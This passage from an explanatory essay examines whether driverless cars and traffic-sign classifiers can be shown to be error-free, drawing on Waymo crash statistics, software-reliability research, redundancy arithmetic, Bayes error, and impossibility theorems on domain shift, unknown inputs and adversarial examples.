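| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the first row. Even without any deaths, they would barely support the claim that its cars are as safe as the average American driver by this measure. That average also includes driving on motorways and country roads, so it isn't a close match for city taxis.

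The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because human drivers cause them more often. Waymo had three such crashes, so the same method puts an upper bound on its rate of about 0.029 per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, about seven times that bound. Demonstrating a difference takes far fewer miles when the difference is large and the event is fairly common.

Measuring a rate precisely is harder than showing that it is below some limit. If a test records $n$ events, chance typically shifts the count by about $\sqrt{n}$. Estimating the true rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, requires $1.96/\sqrt{n}=0.2$, or about 96 events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that, at the death rate for human driving, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the 100-car fleet they assumed. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and averaged roughly 3.4 million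 a week over the following year. At that rate, 8.8 billion miles would take about half a century.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale, and would need other methods. A growing fleet of driverless taxis makes the necessary distances easier to cover than in 2016, but it also makes passengers and other road users part of the test.

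The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo's cars drove their first 100 million miles before the August 2025 release that caused the school-bus fault. Earlier releases already had the feature for getting out of the way of buses, but the fault appeared only when Waymo changed how the cars made predictions. If every release had to start again from zero, Waymo would have to drive 275 million miles without changing anything, which would take about 80 weeks at the recent pace. In practice a company has to assume that most of its earlier evidence still applies, which is reasonable for many updates, although the miles don't prove it.

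### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis existed. The usual target for an airliner's systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once.

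Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but the extrapolation has to go far beyond the data. Another is to have several teams write different versions of the program, so that the system can keep working when one version fails. The benefit depends on whether the versions fail independently, and showing that they do takes about as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody can measure a failure rate this low by testing, though they did not claim that such software must fail often.

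Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using the Bayesian method, which starts with a belief and updates it with evidence. Suppose that before the test every failure rate seems equally plausible. If a system then runs for $t$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $s$ hours without failing is

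$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\,t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

The term $t\,e^{-\lambda t}$ is the updated belief about the failure rate $\lambda$, and $e^{-\lambda s}$ is the chance of surviving $s$ more hours at that rate. When $s=t$, the resulting probability is one half. A car that has driven for 10,000 hours without a certain failure has a 99.99 percent chance of getting through the next hour without it, but only an even chance of getting through another 10,000. For a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day, a day without failures is very little evidence about the coming year.

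Engineers can have more confidence than testing alone would justify if they already have good reasons to expect a very low failure rate, such as a mathematical proof that part of a program is correct or long experience with an almost identical design. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in principle, but noted that for a one-in-a-billion target, nearly all the confidence would have to come from that prior belief. Such a belief is particularly hard to justify for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers instead of rules an engineer can read.

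### Many different surprises

Developers usually look for failures and correct them, rather than passively watching a fleet until it has driven enough miles. Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that whether these corrections steadily lower the failure rate depends on how the surprises are distributed. If there are enough kinds of surprise, each extremely rare, correcting the ones that have already happened may barely reduce the failure rate.

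Two imaginary fleets each meet an average of ten surprises per million miles. The first fleet meets ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per million miles on average. The second meets 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per ten billion miles on average. In both fleets, engineers permanently correct each kind of surprise after seeing it once.

| Distance driven | Surprises per million miles, 10 kinds | Surprises per million miles, 100,000 kinds |
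|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 |
| After 5 million miles | 0.07 | 9.995 |
| After 271 million miles | Almost 0 | 9.7 |

After five million miles, the first fleet has probably seen all ten kinds of surprise. The second has seen about 50 of its 100,000 kinds, so its rate has fallen by 0.05 percent. The two fleets would look the same at the start of a long test drive, and only how often the same kinds of surprise recurred would distinguish them.

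The example is pessimistic because it assumes that each correction solves only one kind of problem. A good model can learn something general from a few unusual cases, as CLIP's smaller losses on rare traffic signs suggested. A surprise also need not cause harm if the car slows down or stops for anything unfamiliar. Waymo's low injury rate is evidence that its cars handle most surprises safely, even if new ones keep appearing.

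Driverless cars still meet some kinds of hazard before developers have a solution. In May 2026 Waymo announced a safety recall of 3,791 driving systems because the cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy at the time. Flooding is a familiar hazard, but a single car may drive for months without meeting it. A fleet spread over several cities will eventually meet many such hazards.

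### Reliable systems with unreliable parts

An engineer might reply that a car doesn't need a perfect classifier. Every part of an airliner can fail, but airliners are still very safe because other parts take over. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye applied this idea to perception in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

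They proposed a target of one death in a billion hours of driving, about a thousandth of the human rate, and estimated that proving it directly would take some 30 billion miles. Their alternative was to build separate perception systems that use different sensors, such as cameras and radar, and test each one on its own. Suppose each of two systems misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will miss one in the same hour with a probability of

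$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

By the rule of three, each system must run for 30,000 hours without a miss to support its own figure, whereas testing the combination directly would take 300 million hours.

However, the two systems may share some causes of failure. Heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at once, and two networks trained on the same wrong labels may make the same mistake. If $p$ is the failure rate of each system and a share $\beta$ of its failures affects both, the joint rate is approximately

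$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

| Share of failures in common | Both fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 1% | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

If 1 percent of failures are shared, the combination is about a hundred times less reliable than the independent calculation suggests. It is still a hundred times more reliable than either system alone, so redundancy is well worth having. But almost all of the remaining failures are shared, so improving the sensors individually will help only if it reduces these shared failures.

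Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew that perfect independence was unrealistic, so they allowed joint failures to be more common than the product of the separate rates, by up to a fixed factor. With a factor of ten, the two systems would fail together once in ten million hours. It is hard to show that the factor is ten and not a hundred. Confirming directly that both systems fail together less than once in a million hours would take three million hours without a joint failure, which is the same problem Butler and Finelli raised. Engineers can look for shared causes of failure in advance, for example by testing both systems in rain or blinding a camera, but they may not think of all of them.

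How a car combines two systems also affects misses and false alarms differently. If it brakes when either system reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both systems miss it, but it brakes for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when they agree, false alarms become rare and misses nearly double. A third system allows a majority vote, so that either kind of error requires two systems to be wrong at once. If three independent systems each fail once in 10,000 hours, any of three pairs could fail together, and a majority would be wrong about once in 33 million hours.

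Extra sensors can't help if the fault comes after perception. When Waymo's cars drove on because their software classified them as blocking the bus, a second camera that also detected the stop arm would have made no difference. The remote assistant gave a second opinion on whether the bus's signals were on, but the answer was wrong, and the car drove on after it had already stopped. A more cautious rule would have kept it there until the car's software and the assistant both had high confidence that the signals were off. That would prevent some violations, but more cars would wait behind buses that had finished loading.

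### The cost of each further nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent has two, and each further nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, Karpathy called progress in self-driving a "march of nines" and said each nine takes about the same amount of work. He had a nearly perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014 and thought the technology was close. He estimated that the team at Tesla later got through two or three nines in his five years there.

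If each nine takes an amount of effort $k$, the failure rate after total effort $E$ is

$$p=10^{-E/k}.$$

The failure rate keeps falling but never reaches zero, so on this view a perfect system would take unlimited effort. The amount of testing needed grows even faster, because by the rule of three, an error-free test has to be ten times as long for each extra nine of reliability.

| Reliability | Failures per million trials | Error-free trials needed to support it |
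|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 30 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 10 | 300,000 |

Karpathy was unimpressed by AI demonstrations in general, because one that works 90 percent of the time has reached only the first nine of reliability. Where mistakes can do serious harm, he expected a long delay between a demonstration and a useful product. He included professional software, because one error can expose millions of people's personal data. He also expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, to take about another decade.

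Karpathy's claim about nines is a practitioner's rule of thumb. He was vague about the number of nines and didn't define a trial, which matters because a 99.9 percent success rate per journey is far less demanding than the same rate per video frame. There is also no strong reason for the effort per nine to stay constant. In the imaginary fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each nine takes about 23 billion miles, and that distance stays the same only because every kind is equally rare. If some kinds are rarer than others, engineers meet and correct the common ones first, and each later nine takes more driving. Redundancy can make later nines easier to reach, since combining two independent systems with four nines each gives eight.

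Even if each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it doesn't have to take the same amount of time. A company with more money, engineers and cars can do the work sooner, and better general models may reduce the work by supplying knowledge that Tesla's team had to teach its networks separately. If AI systems take over part of the engineering, the nines could come even faster. Five years at one company, with different technology, is weak evidence for a forecast about the whole field.

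Many tasks need less reliability than driving. A program that writes reports can be useful with a 95 percent success rate if someone checks the result, and a failed attempt often wastes only a few minutes. Karpathy acknowledged that failures are less serious in many jobs. His argument applies best to work where errors do serious harm before anyone can correct them.

Waymo's record since the interview partly supports both sides. Its cars have driven far enough, with few enough serious injuries, that it is hard to call them a demonstration. But Karpathy had also pointed out that remote staff still help driverless cars, so companies have partly moved the human out of sight rather than removed the need for one. The car in Austin showed this dependence three months later, when it sent a question to Michigan and the human there answered it wrongly.

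## Whether zero error is possible in principle

Testing can't prove that a classifier makes no errors, but such a classifier might still exist. If every possible image had exactly one correct answer, a list of all the images with their answers would be an error-free rule in the mathematical sense, even though nobody could write it out. There are more than $10^{6500}$ possible colour images of just 30 by 30 pixels.

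Theorems that seem to rule out perfect classifiers concern different questions: whether an error-free rule exists, whether a training method can reliably find it, and whether anyone can verify that it is error-free. A theorem about training, for example, doesn't show that no error-free rule exists.

### Images that do not determine the answer

The Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could have, is

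$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-\max_y P(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the sign is of type $y$ when the camera records image $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all images the camera records. The best possible program picks the most probable type, so on image $x$ it is wrong with probability $1-\max_y P(y\mid x)$.

Suppose a car's camera records 10,000 distant signs, each of which is a 60 or an 80. The image is clear for 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 all produce the same blur; 700 of these are 60s and 300 are 80s. The best guess for the blur is "60", which is wrong 300 times, so the Bayes error is 3 percent. A better network can't reduce it, because the blurred 60s and 80s look identical.

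As the car gets closer, it takes a second picture, in which the sign looks like the right number 95 percent of the time. Of the 700 blurred 60s, 665 look like a 60 in this picture and 35 look like an 80. Of the 300 blurred 80s, 285 look like an 80 and 15 look like a 60. A program that uses the second picture is therefore wrong 35 + 15 = 50 times instead of 300.

| Second picture | Errors on the 1,000 blurred signs | Bayes error over all 10,000 |
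|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3% |
| Right 95% of the time | 50 | 0.5% |
| Right 99.9% of the time | 1 | 0.01% |
| Always right | 0 | 0 |

Another picture can never raise the Bayes error, since a program could ignore it, but it doesn't always lower it. If snow covers the digits on a speed limit sign, a closer picture won't help, though a map could still supply the limit. The Bayes error therefore depends on what information the car has, which engineers can change. For any fixed set of inputs, though, a Bayes error above zero means that precision and recall can't both be perfect. If the same image sometimes comes from a 60 sign and sometimes from an 80 sign, a program that reports a 60 will raise some false alarms, and one that doesn't will miss some 60s.

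*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple way to estimate the Bayes error for two-class tasks without training a classifier. Many people label each image, and the estimate is the average, over all images, of the share who chose the less popular answer. If 45 of 50 people choose "animal" and 5 choose "artefact", that image contributes 10 percent.

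They tried this on CIFAR-10, using about 50 people's labels for each image and merging the ten classes into two. A recent network's error rate was below the estimated minimum, which should be impossible. The likely explanation is that the labellers saw only 32-by-32-pixel versions of the pictures, while the original labels began as the search terms used to find the full-sized ones. When the team scored the network against labels drawn from the labellers' answers instead, its error rate was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing, the estimate was 3.5 percent and a network's error rate was 3.9 percent. The original photographs are much clearer, so some of that 3.5 percent probably came from shrinking them.

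It would be hard to show with this method that the Bayes error for signs is exactly zero. Even if the labellers' answers gave the true probabilities, the guarantee that Ishida and colleagues prove for 10,000 images only places the estimate within about 0.7 percentage points of the Bayes error. People may also disagree about an image that does contain the answer. In the 2011 German competition, the winning program read speed limits more accurately than the best person, so an estimate based on human uncertainty about a small, blurred number can be too high.

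### New countries and new cameras

Even if a perfect rule exists, a manufacturer has to find it from examples, which may come from a different country or camera. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the error rate after such a shift, for tasks with two classes:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda.$$

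The classifier $h$ belongs to a family of rules $H$, such as all the networks of a certain design. Its error rate is $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the source data, where the training examples came from, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on the target data, where the car will drive. The distributions of source and target images are $D_S$ and $D_T$. Two rules in the family may disagree at different rates on source and target images, and the divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ is twice the largest such difference for any pair. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest total of source and target error that a single rule in the family can achieve.

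Suppose a network gets 0.5 percent of German signs wrong, half the divergence between German and Polish images is 6 percent, and $\lambda$ is 1 percent. Its error rate on Polish signs is then at most 7.5 percent. The true rate could still be zero, so a large bound doesn't show that the network will fail. If the family contains two rules that always agree on pictures from the old camera and always disagree on pictures from the new one, half the divergence is 100 percent. The bound then allows any error rate on pictures from the new camera, even if the network makes no mistakes on pictures from the old one.

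To use the bound, engineers have to estimate the divergence from photographs, and the theorem adds an allowance for error in that estimate. The allowance depends on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of images that its rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled photographs from each country, the allowance alone is about 68 percentage points, so the bound cannot certify a low error rate, let alone zero. Large networks typically have a far higher VC dimension.

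The remaining term, $\lambda$, is large when no single rule works in both places. A red ring around the number 50 means 50 mph in Britain and 50 km/h in France, so no program that sees only the sign can give the right speed in both countries. One program can be right in both if it only has to report the number, or if it also receives the car's position.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines what a training method can achieve with labelled source images and unlabelled target images. It considers three assumptions: that the two sets of images are similar, that one rule in the family does well on both, and that the same image always has the same correct label in both sets (covariate shift).

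Similarity and a good common rule together are enough for learning, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. For example, suppose that two rules are both correct by day but give opposite answers at night, when only one of them is right. The manufacturer has labelled daytime images but only unlabelled night-time ones. Its training data is the same whichever rule is right, so no method can reliably pick the right one. If a classifier is wrong on 30 percent of night images in one case, it is wrong on 70 percent in the other. Any classifier therefore has a night-time error rate of at least 50 percent in one of the two cases.

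A perfect rule exists in this example, and the correct answer for each image never changes, but the training data isn't enough to determine the rule. Similarity between source and target images also doesn't guarantee success if no single rule works well on both. In another of the paper's examples, source and target images alternate along a line, like odd and even numbers. The source images all have the answer "no", but the target images could all be "no" or all be "yes".

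These are worst cases. A 60 sign has the same digits at night, so a designer who knows this has a good reason to reject a rule that reverses its answers after dark. The theorems show that this reason doesn't come from the unlabelled images. A single labelled night image would be enough to reject the rule in this example, and a manufacturer can label thousands. But Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that without labels from the target conditions, the number of images required can grow without limit as the number of possible images grows, even under very strong assumptions. Most of those images can be unlabelled, which makes them much cheaper to collect.

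### Signs that are not on the list

A classifier for the open world also has to recognise when a sign belongs to none of its classes, although its training data contains only known ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out when this is possible. They call the task learnable if some training method approaches the best rule in its family as the training data grows, for any unknown inputs within a given range.

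The task can become unlearnable when known and unknown inputs overlap. Suppose snow makes 20 percent of known signs and 20 percent of unknown signs look identical, and the program can tell all the others apart. If 10 percent of the signs on the road are unknown, treating the snowy images as known gives an error rate of 2 percent (20 percent of 10 percent), and treating them as unknown gives 18 percent. If 90 percent are unknown, the two error rates swap. The training images include no unknown signs, so they are the same in both cases, and no method can make the right choice in both.

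The general condition is that for every share $\alpha$ of unknown inputs,

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the error on known inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ the error on unknown ones, $R^{\alpha}$ the error on the mixture, and "inf" the lowest value that the family can reach. In the snow example, one rule makes no errors on known signs, and another makes none on unknown signs by rejecting everything, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is 2 percent when $\alpha$ is 10 percent, so the condition fails. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) describes the requirement in similar terms, as a need for rules that are best on known and unknown inputs at the same time.

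Fang and colleagues conclude that no method works if the unknown inputs can be anything, because they may then overlap with the known ones. They also prove a second impossibility result for cases without overlap, which applies when the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, some of its rules accept infinitely many inputs as known, and every input is rejected by at least one rule.

For one basic type of neural network, the task without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since each pixel has a limited number of values. But there are $10^{6500}$ possible images, so learning the task could require far more training data than any company could collect.

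The results are more encouraging when unknown images clearly differ from known ones in both subject and style. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to a measure that needs no threshold, the probability that a random known image gets a higher score than a random unknown one. This measure doesn't depend on how common unknown inputs are, but overlap between known and unknown images can still make the task unlearnable. The researchers advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. New road signs are a difficult case because designers deliberately give them the same shapes, colours and lettering as existing ones.

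Detectors have also failed on unknown objects that a person can easily tell apart from the known ones. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues tested detectors trained on 20 classes, including cows and horses but not elephants. Faster R-CNN labelled an elephant as a cow with a score of 0.96 and as a horse with a score of 0.93. Another detector, RetinaNet, labelled an unknown object as a cow with a score of 0.77.

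Faster R-CNN had a "background" class for everything it should ignore. It learned this class from parts of pictures that contained none of the 20 kinds of object it was trained to detect, but no training set can sample every other kind of thing in the world. RetinaNet scores each known class separately and should give all of them low scores when none is present. Dhamija and colleagues point out that such detectors can still give a high score to something far from any training example. The YOLO detectors first estimate whether a region contains a known object, but this estimate was also high for many unknown objects.

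These detectors are several years old, and a confident mistake by one doesn't show that every detector must make it. The theorems rule out a guarantee under certain conditions but don't predict how often a good detector will fail. Still, newer systems also make confident mistakes. The Indian sign reader, for example, confidently mistook a decorative board for a direction sign.

### Small changes chosen by an attacker

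An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a property of high-dimensional spaces to prove that, under certain assumptions, every classifier has adversarial examples.

On a globe with a radius of 1, half the surface lies north of the equator. Extending this half southwards by a distance of 0.1 increases its share to about 55 percent. On a sphere in 2,700 dimensions, the same extension covers more than 99.9999 percent of the surface, so almost every point in one half is within 0.1 of the other half. A theorem called the isoperimetric inequality shows that extending any other region of the same size by this distance covers at least as much of the surface, so a classifier can't avoid this by drawing a boundary of a different shape.

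A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels is a point in 2,700 dimensions, one for each colour value, with every value between 0 and 1. For a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images, a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within distance $\epsilon$ of an image with a different answer, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

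$U$ measures how concentrated the class's images are. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over all possible images, and larger if they fill only a small part of that space. With $U=1$ and $\epsilon=1$, the probability is at least 99.97 percent. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing each colour value by about 5 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which a person would hardly notice.

But images with $U=1$ look like random static, unlike pictures of signs. If a class used only half the range of each colour value, for example because all its images were dark, $U$ would be $2^{2700}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until $\epsilon$ reached about 17. That is a change of a third of the full range in every colour value, which anyone would see. Real signs vary far less than all possible dark images, so we can learn little about them from the theorem unless we can measure $U$.

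Shafahi and colleagues discuss this limitation. They compared enlarged images of handwritten digits with CIFAR-10 photographs of almost the same number of dimensions and found the photographs much easier to attack. They attribute this to the photographs' greater variety, which means a lower $U$. They consider the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the images, the attacker's strength and how one measures a small change. They conclude that nobody can know the exact properties of real images, though they suspect the limits on robustness are worse than intuition suggests.

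Later work gives reasons for optimism. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the images are concentrated in small parts of the space, and that a stronger form of concentration guarantees one. It also presents a provably robust classifier for data close to certain flat surfaces, although real images might not have this structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that, in four image collections, the distance between images from different classes was three to seven times the size of the changes that researchers usually allow an attacker. Apart from a handful of very noisy images, a rule could therefore classify these collections both accurately and robustly.

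That doesn't settle the matter for images outside the collections. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that the impossibility results no longer apply if each class is confined to small regions, but that a robust classifier still might not exist, because the regions of different classes could be too close together. Checking whether classes of natural images are confined this way is generally intractable.

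Even when a perfect rule exists, a trained network may not learn it. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studied an artificial task in which the two classes lie on concentric spheres, so measuring the distance from the centre classifies every point correctly. For a network that has learned this task imperfectly, the only way to make adversarial examples rarer is to reduce its ordinary errors. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves, again from an isoperimetric inequality, that adversarial examples exist for several kinds of network with random weights. Training changes the weights, so this doesn't show that every trained network has adversarial examples.

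A classifier could also make no errors on ordinary photographs and still have adversarial examples, if those examples appear only when an attacker creates them. The theorem therefore does not rule out zero error on a fixed distribution of ordinary images. It matters for the stronger claim that a classifier will be right under any future conditions, which include deliberate attacks. The theorem does not apply if the classifier is allowed to answer "I don't know", but an attacker could then try to make it refuse to read a real sign.

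### Easier signs and narrower conditions

None of these theorems rules out an error-free classifier for clear, close views of familiar signs. In the German tests, the best person made no errors on signs more than 45 pixels across, which suggests that these images nearly always contain enough information to identify the sign. There is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't use the same information. The evidence is limited, because the test was small and people also labelled the images, but it is good evidence that the Bayes error for such views is very low.

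Engineers can also restrict where and when the system operates. For example, an automatic shuttle bus could run on a fixed route with 40 signs, which staff inspect every morning. The shuttle would store the position and meaning of each sign, so it could stop if it failed to detect one where expected. It would run only in daylight and stay in the depot when a sensor detected snow. These restrictions would leave far fewer possible surprises, making the task close to a closed world.

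The shuttle still has to detect when it has left its permitted conditions, which resembles the problem of detecting unknown inputs. But it can use its position, a clock and a weather sensor instead of inferring everything from the image. Someone also has to enforce the restrictions. If a road crew puts up a temporary speed limit without telling the operator, the list of 40 signs is wrong. Under these restrictions, the shuttle can't go anywhere else or run at night, and a passenger car with the same limits would be hard to sell.

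Another option is to change the signs. If 60 and 80 signs had different shapes, a program might still tell them apart when blur hides the digits. A sign could also carry a pattern of 24 black and white cells. The extended Golay code, a standard error-correcting code, contains 4,096 such patterns, enough for every category in the TS-1M collection, and any two of them differ in at least eight cells. If the camera misreads up to three cells, the true pattern is still the closest match, so the program can correct them. If it misreads four, the program can detect the error and give no answer.

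If the camera misread each cell 1 percent of the time, independently, the program would decline to answer for about 87 signs in a million and give a wrong answer for at most 4. If the camera misread only 0.1 percent of cells, wrong answers would fall below one in 20 billion. The error rate never reaches zero, and snow across half the panel would hide too many cells at once, but the code makes errors much rarer without a better camera.

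A sign could also transmit its limit by radio, with a digital signature to prevent forgery. The car would then hardly need to recognise the sign visually. It could still miss a sign if the transmitter failed, and it would have to work out whether the message applied to its own road. An installer could also program the wrong limit, just as a road crew can put up the wrong sign today. Old signs would remain in use alongside the new ones for many years. The Vienna treaty gave countries fifteen years to replace even ordinary painted metal signs.

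### What a proof would have to cover

A company might build an error-free sign reader but be unable to show this by testing. A mathematical proof could in principle do better, since it can cover untested cases.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a neural network gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a particular photograph. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues noted that the methods then available considered only training images, and that robustness on those images often did not carry over reliably to new ones. Even a proof for every image in a large test set would not cover photographs taken later.

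Proving that the answers are correct also requires an exact definition of a correct answer. Nobody has a mathematical definition of which images show a 60 sign, given that the sign may be faded, tilted or half-hidden. Engineers usually rely on labelled examples because they can't write such a definition. El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error method avoids this problem only by making assumptions that nobody can prove for photographs.

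The 24-cell pattern is easier because the code defines the correct answer. There are only 16,777,216 possible patterns of black and white cells, and a computer can run the decoding program on all of them. If every answer follows the code's rules, the engineers have completely verified the decoding. They would still have to show that the camera captures the right cells from a real sign, and dirt, glare and damage can affect that step in ways that no list of patterns covers.
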